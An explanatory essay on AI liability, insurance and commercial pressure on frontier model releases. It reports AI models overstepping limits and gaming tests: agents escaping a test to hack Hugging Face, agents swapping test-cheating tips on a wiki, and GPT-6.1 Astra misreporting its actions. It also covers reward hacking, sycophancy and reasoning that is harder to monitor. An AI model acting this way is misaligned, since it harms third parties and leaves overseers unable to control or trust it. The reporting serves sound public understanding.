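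Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of this rule for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that American law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Someone who injures a neighbour by blasting with dynamite must pay even if they did the blasting properly, and so must the owner of a pet tiger that bites. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. A developer would then save money by finding safer methods that no standard yet requires, or by dropping its most dangerous projects. But it would also pay for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent, which could keep useful products off the market.

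The developer may not bear the final cost of liability either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model and the firms that build products on it. In this model, making the provider liable gives it more reason to take precautions, since they reduce the accident costs it must pay. But the provider can also pass the expected cost on through higher access fees, which shrink the market and leave both the provider and the firms with less reason to invest in safety. On balance, liability raises safety spending if precautions can remove most of the accident costs, and lowers it otherwise.

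Under either rule, the victim must still prove causation, which is hardest when a malicious actor directly caused the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI has also invoked freedom of speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack, and who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, rejects that defense.

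Strict liability would weaken the first defence, because it does not require fault, so what OpenAI knew would matter less. A court would still have to decide whether the chatbot's answers made a difference, since the man might have attacked anyway.

Liability is even harder to apply when model weights are stolen. A law could make a developer liable for whatever a thief does with its model, which would give the developer a reason it now lacks to buy more security. But the developer cannot see how a thief uses the copy, so victims might never learn which model the attacker had.

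### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, or would leave no court to sue in. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters, so ordinary compensation would not cover it. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk in advance through punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual loss. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that could have been far worse.

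Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 10,000, and a 10% chance of causing a related but minor accident that costs 50. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 100. Since the developer could never pay 10,000, the court adds 1,000 to the damages for the minor accident. At a 10% chance, the added damages have an expected cost of 100, so before starting the project the developer faces an expected cost equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe, on top of the ordinary damages for the accident.

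A claimant would have to prove the minor harm and its cause, and then persuade the court that the same conduct risked something much worse. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) criticises the proposal, noting that judges and juries would have to estimate how closely the minor harm is connected to the worse one. They would have little evidence for that estimate. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 1% would add 100 to the damages instead of 1,000.

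Liability might also lead developers to prevent the smaller accidents that bring punitive damages, or "warning shots", while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil accepts this possibility in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. Weil would therefore base the damages on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. This is the right measure, but it is even harder to estimate than the chance of catastrophe.

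A firm with assets of 150 cannot pay either 1,050 or 10,000. Punitive damages make the developer more likely to owe a smaller amount, but they don't ensure that it can pay. That is one reason to combine them with insurance, as Weil does. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil in February, described a scheme of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

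All this would require new law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in American law: victims must prove negligence, and punitive damages are seldom available. Weil is confident in this description but calls the proposed changes much more controversial. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung also take the danger seriously, but they think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability acts directly on the externality. The case for regulation is stronger when a disaster would leave nobody alive to sue.

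### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every developer to carry insurance for more than it could pay alone, so that victims could collect from the insurer. Whether the developer would also take more care depends on how the insurer sets the premium, as the two-firm game shows. In each case below, firm A gains 20 by rushing, before any liability.

| Arrangement | What rushing adds to A's expected costs | What victims receive after a disaster | Does A rush? |
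|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, assets of 150 | 15 | 150 | Yes |
| Full insurance, same premium for every firm | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium based on A's own risk | 100 | 1,000 | No |
| Insurance up to a legal cap of 400, premium based on A's own risk | 40 | 400 | No |

In the second case, insurance makes A's incentives worse, because A no longer risks even its 150. Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Insurers can limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any claim, inspecting the customer's work, requiring certain precautions or refusing cover.

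Insurers do not always manage risk well. Trout cites critics, notably the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who found that insurers underpriced risks to win business and failed to coordinate with one another. Some insurers helped customers avoid liability through token compliance or by hiding information. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only under certain conditions, and that it is most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm bystanders.

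An AI insurer would have no long record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout expects insurers instead to work out step by step how an accident might happen, as they do for nuclear power. Even a rough premium might help, because the developers furthest ahead are likely to include those that underestimated the danger most, and a premium would make them budget for someone else's estimate of it. This method may be harder to apply to AI, because frontier developers replace their models every few months, while the reactors that nuclear insurers inspect stay much the same for decades.

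Existing insurance would cover few catastrophes. Trout reports that brokers expect today's policies to cover most of the harms AI has caused so far, such as false answers and copyright violations, though some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Almost all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An attack by a hostile state using a stolen model could easily count as a warlike act. Policies also limit how much the insurer pays on each claim. If a developer's limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, its insurer pays $5 million in total.

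Insurers could change the wording of their policies more easily than they could raise the money to pay claims. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes as well as AI. This explains Trout's upper limit of $20 billion for a single company. With that limit, an insurance mandate would add little deterrence for the richest developers, which can already pay that much themselves.

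### A mutual owned by the developers

A mutual is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier developers use one to insure each other against catastrophe, and Trout also prefers a mutual to commercial insurance. Each developer would then lose money when another was careless, so it would have a reason to monitor the others and share the cost of safety research.

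In the two-firm game, suppose that A and B agree through the mutual to pay up to 150 each after any disaster, whichever firm caused it. Victims now receive 300 instead of 150. A's own expected bill for rushing is still 15, so A still wants to rush. But A's rushing now also raises B's expected bill by 15, and B can demand an inspection or a higher premium. Without that supervision, the mutual improves compensation but does not change A's behaviour.

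American nuclear utilities have such a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout cites a case in which a utility did not heed the institute's warnings. The institute then took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

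Frontier developers would find it harder to supervise each other than the utilities did. When the utilities set up these bodies, most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost nothing by letting other utilities inspect their plants. An AI company would have to show its unreleased work to the rivals most able to use it. An independent staff of inspectors could reduce this problem, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* stresses that the mutual must be independent of any single member. Trout would also bar developers from meeting an insurance mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers.

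Commercial insurers can handle fraud and everyday errors, so a mutual insurer owned by AI developers would not have to cover them. The mutual's main weakness is that it would have only a few members, all selling similar technology, so one flaw could lead to claims against several of them at once.

Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The price of these bonds would also indicate how serious investors think the danger is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* questions whether this would work well, because developers know much more about their models than investors do.

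For still larger losses, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums in advance. The government couldn't pay claims after human extinction, so premiums for that risk would work as a tax on dangerous projects, and the state could spend the proceeds on safety.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has run a scheme of this kind for nuclear power since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act made the owner of a reactor liable to the public for nuclear accidents, arranged insurance to pay the claims, and capped the total. Congress meant it to encourage private investment in a new industry, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065. As Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, the money comes in two layers:

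- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
- If damages exceed that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of 5% can raise this to $165.9 million.

Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress decides whether victims get more. Owners pay the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

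Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a nuclear plant must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims need to prove much less than in an ordinary negligence case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the insurance also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. This is a useful precedent for AI because victims can be compensated even when a malicious actor is to blame.

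The system's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the litigation did not end until 2003. No American accident has gone beyond the first layer of cover, so nobody knows how well the second would work.

The cap on nuclear operators' liability is a subsidy, though this was once disputed. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), compares it to the government paying a driver's insurance bill, which helps the driver whether or not the car crashes. The more important question is how large the subsidy is. One academic study put it as high as $33 million per reactor per year, and a correction that Heyes co-wrote cut this about tenfold. Heyes then called both estimates unreliable,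 because they assumed that insurers knew the true chance of a disaster and had priced it correctly.

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies to estimate the subsidy that reactors receive from the cap on their liability. Its estimate was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and it warned against treating the figure as precise. Its figures for the worst accident, a frequency of three in 100 million years and damage of $500 billion, multiply to only $15,000 a year, so they do not explain the total. After half a century of experience with reactors, estimates of the subsidy still differed more than fiftyfold, and estimates for AI would probably differ more.

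A subsidy doesn't necessarily make accidents more likely. Heyes notes that a nuclear operator stands to lose a great deal even under the cap, including its own plant and its reputation, and that inspectors may prevent it from cutting corners. But no operator faces close to the full cost of the worst case. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

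Trout's 2024 proposal follows the nuclear model closely. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance for these events, and the law would cap their liability. The argument for a cap is that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap set well above its assets does not reduce what victims receive and makes the risk insurable. In the two-firm game, a cap of 400 on a firm worth 150 has both effects.

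The argument depends on the cap being higher than the developer's assets. A cap of $20 billion would suit the insurance market, but it would protect Alphabet from damages that it could easily pay. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers little more careful. Commercial insurers will cover only a tenth of that amount, so the remaining $180 billion would have to come from developers themselves, a mutual or the state. A second layer like the one used for nuclear power could raise part of it. Five frontier developers would need to pay $3 billion each to match the $15 billion available from 95 reactors, and the largest of them could afford considerably more.

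Responsibility for harm is also easier to prove with nuclear power than with AI. A reactor stays in one place, and investigators can usually identify the source of a radioactive release. An AI model can run on thousands of machines and, once someone has copied its weights, on machines the developer knows nothing about.

### Lawsuits and legislation in late 2026

Most of the cases now before American courts concern harm to individual chatbot users rather than catastrophes. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a couple's allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents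 victims, announced further negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

These claims are allegations, and each family has to show that the chatbot contributed to what happened. The families have some advantages over the victims of a large, diffuse harm, because the victim and the product are known and there is often a written record of the conversation.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. To win on the first claim, a state must show that the company misled the public, which may be easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman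 Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit from Texas in October.

Some of the states' complaints go beyond harm to users and accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Iowa has brought a separate claim over the company's tests of autonomous agents. If such claims succeed, rushing would cost developers money even if no catastrophe had occurred.

In an earlier case, a mother sued a smaller company, Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, so the case gives later claimants little help in proving causation.

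The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when a defective one harms them. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's broader Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies strict liability to defective software, including AI, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court may presume either one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance, so a claimant who wins can still collect only what the company is able to pay.

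## How commercial pressure enters decisions to release a model

Several states accuse OpenAI of rushing releases. Judging whether a developer rushed, and whether it did so for money, requires looking at what happened between the end of training and the launch, and at what people said when they decided to go ahead. A reason given at the time is much better evidence of a commercial motive than the fact that the company stood to profit, because careful releases make money too.

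### From finished training to launch

In May 2025, after withdrawing a faulty update to one of the models in ChatGPT, OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI runs automated tests of a finished model's skills, such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced employees talk to the model at length to look for faults the tests miss. Safety tests mostly check whether a malicious user could do harm with the model and how it answers questions about subjects like suicide. If the model might be at the frontier, staff also check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave. Once the model passes the safety checks, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of customers and compares their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test).

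If the tests reveal a danger, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters or hold the model back, all of which take time. In early 2025, only some test results could block a launch at OpenAI. The company tested for deception and invented facts mostly to track its progress, so a model could do badly on those tests and still go on sale. In its account, OpenAI does not name the person or committee that makes the final decision.

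Testing comes last, so if the launch date is fixed and training overruns by two weeks, testers have two weeks less. Once a rival launches, a company may lose customers while it keeps testing, and a company that is raising money wants a new model to show investors. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, money that frontier developers will have to earn back. Even without cancelling a test, managers under this pressure can shorten it, run it on an unfinished version of the model, or accept an ambiguous result as good enough.

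OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with its o3 model in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the tests said the testing had become less thorough, and sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

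Automation could explain much of the drop from months to days, but not why OpenAI, as the newspaper reported, had run one of its more expensive tests only on older and weaker models. In that test, specialists train a model further on dangerous material to find out how much it could help a determined attacker, which requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI said that no standard required such testing and that it documented its practices openly. There is good evidence that the schedule became shorter, but the evidence that competition caused this comes from unnamed people who may have had only a partial view of the managers' reasons.

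### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew was to its GPT-4o model. The company released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

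The fault came from a stage of training in which an algorithm scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. OpenAI had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that tell them they are right. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

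Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and customers in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none had identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

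A New York Times investigation later that year, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is more critical. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but managers overruled them when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. The investigation itself, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the company as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions it needed from investors.

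In both accounts, a good result with users outweighed the doubts of staff. OpenAI emphasises that users liked the model, while the newspaper emphasises that they returned to it. Returning users are worth money, but they are also a fair sign that a product is useful, so the same figure could have persuaded a manager who cared only about revenue or one who cared only about users. Haste is not a very good explanation, because neither account mentions a deadline or a rival's launch, and an update to a chatbot's manner could have waited a week with little harm.

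An honest mistake is enough to explain the decision to launch. Commercial pressure may explain why, before then, OpenAI had a precise measure of whether customers approved of a model but none of whether pleasing them did harm. The case also weakens the argument that customers will punish the faults they run into, because customers in the A/B test liked this one. OpenAI promised to let faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block future launches, even when A/B results looked good.

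### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability.

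A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. The harm came from the testing itself, whereas most of the checks described above protect the public from a model after launch. Some of the harm was to another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that the company then added no further security measures.

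*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly when outside researchers report a flaw. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some AI development. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

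This is the most direct evidence of a commercial motive in any of these cases, because the executives gave the release schedule as their reason before anything had gone wrong. But the newspaper paraphrases their answer, the executives may have believed the existing monitoring was good enough, and more monitoring might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own report describes two earlier signs of trouble. In May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with each other and going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios reports no commercial reason for that decision, and the staff may have misjudged something they had never seen before. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

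OpenAI also found a technical cause. Training had sometimes rewarded models for results they got by unauthorised means, which would have taught them to try such means again. A company with no rivals could make the same mistake, though it might have more time to notice it.

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and 杨 adds Google to the list. Such models may be hard for anyone to contain, or the same competition may make every developer careless. The disclosures alone are not enough to tell which, but they are evidence against blaming one badly run company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the Times that OpenAI had both poor controls and sloppy training, but that the other companies were not much better. OpenAI did have the most incidents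 that its own staff considered alarming.

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. For about two months in 2026, its agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI said that it had already disclosed similar behaviour and that the industry has no standard for reporting such events. The lack of a standard is a real problem, but silence also suited OpenAI, which was about to launch a new model. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face break-in, but it set the terms. The researchers had a few days on site and could cover only about a week of events. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the company's own report and on employees who talk to journalists.

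### A cancelled launch, a postponed share offering and a delayed training run

OpenAI's next decision was to hold a model back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At the end of September it dropped the October launch, and *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions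 accurately.

A safety test therefore stopped a product weeks from sale, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always win. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution by then. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had told it to preserve documents. Another break-in by a model that had just failed a test of staying within its limits would have been very difficult to defend in court. If that influenced the decision, it suggests that legal risk can make a developer more careful.

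OpenAI had gone ahead with its previous launch, GPT-6 Astra, despite a known weakness. The company's own tests had found that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and Nolan reports that some of its researchers had warned about this. OpenAI may have thought that being harder to monitor was less serious than misbehaving in a test, which is a defensible view, or it may have been less willing to give up its main launch of the season. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 but wanted to know how OpenAI had reached that decision. He said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

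Altman also postponed OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman wanted to wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This reason is plausible, because public shareholders would add to the pressure for quick results. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who expect a return too, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Lawsuits and hostile headlines might have led the company to postpone the share sale in any case. The postponement spared OpenAI one source of pressure, but it isn't evidence that the company would delay releasing a model.

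Investors may react badly to calls for restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI agreed within a day. AI companies' shares fell that week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the developers' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In comments quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said that monitoring and other safety measures have "significant costs", but that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

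On 30 November Amodei went further and acted alone, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

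A delay in pretraining sets a developer back more than a delay in publishing a finished model, because it also pushes back everything that follows. Its effect on danger seems to be much smaller than its length suggests. In a December response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the 42-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and nobody can check it yet. The effect may be this small because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay and its rivals are free to continue all their work.

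The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic might achieve with the time. If six weeks of work prevents a theft of its weights, or a break-in like the one in July, the delay would be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. The announcement is stronger evidence of motive than Altman's postponement, since Anthropic gave up time in a race where leads last only months. But it could also help the company's reputation while it sells shares, so both a sincere developer and a calculating one might have accepted a six-week delay.

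### Warnings from employees and to investors

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published his reasons in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He thought its habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared had become too dangerous, and that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants.

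Robinson blamed the pace of work and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. His account is more useful because he focuses on pace and had seen a dozen launches from the inside. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, a few days before his essay appeared, supports the claim about slowing down.

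Some employees had raised similar concerns about security with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some came away believing that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They inferred this from their conversations, so it is weaker evidence than a stated reason, but it suggests that the executives' answer in 2026 was not a single lapse.

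People who raise such concerns need to feel safe doing so. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from sending the kind of email that executives set aside before the July break-in.

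Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. According to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, responded that he personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. People who hold both beliefs can approve a release without putting profit first, because they think the danger lies in later models. Critics would answer that sales of current models fund the development of those later ones.

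Basu reports that Anthropic, in its share filing, both warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. American companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and those that leave one out may face lawsuits. The warning is therefore partly legal protection, and it reveals little about how Anthropic decides whether to release a particular model. But if the company releases a model too early, its managers cannot say they had not thought of the danger.

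In his 8 October essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged employees who put safety first to quit. The argument for leaving is that skilled researchers are scarce, so losing them slows a company down, which an internal email may not do. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring changed nothing, at least until after the break-in. The argument for staying is that somebody has to run the tests. If everyone who cared about safety had already left OpenAI in September, there might have been nobody to report that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

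## Whether voluntary commitments and company structures hold

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, after it did badly in safety tests. Before it has a finished model to sell, a developer can also decide which test results would stop it. It sets these out in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The strictest frameworks include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards fall short.

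A voluntary commitment matters most when keeping it is expensive. If no law enforces it, whether the company keeps it depends on its reputation, its staff and the people who can replace its managers.

### From a threshold to a consequence

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

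The policy sets thresholds, which are capabilities that would make a model too dangerous for the usual precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with only a basic scientific education who want to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company tests whether its models have reached this threshold. If one has, the policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and tighter protection of the model weights. Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") and has applied them to the relevant models since May 2025. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

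Testing has proved harder than the policy assumed. In the post announcing its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at what it called a reasonable cost. If the next set of safeguards were ruinously expensive, a company could conclude from similarly ambiguous results that its model had not quite reached the threshold.

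In early February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to write a formal case that it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy removed the threshold. Williams and Freund note that a single, higher threshold for automated research replaced it, and that Anthropic no longer promises to write the formal case.

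### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | It may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic does not train or release the model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
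| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | The strongest measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No general promise, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause | As in 3.0 |

The first version required an extreme emergency. Its example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help to stop. The second version required only a rival with weaker safeguards, though Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. So for the last 16 months of the pause commitment, Anthropic could set it aside because of a competitor's behaviour. Few readers noticed, partly because the company kept describing the policy in stronger terms. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not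 to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

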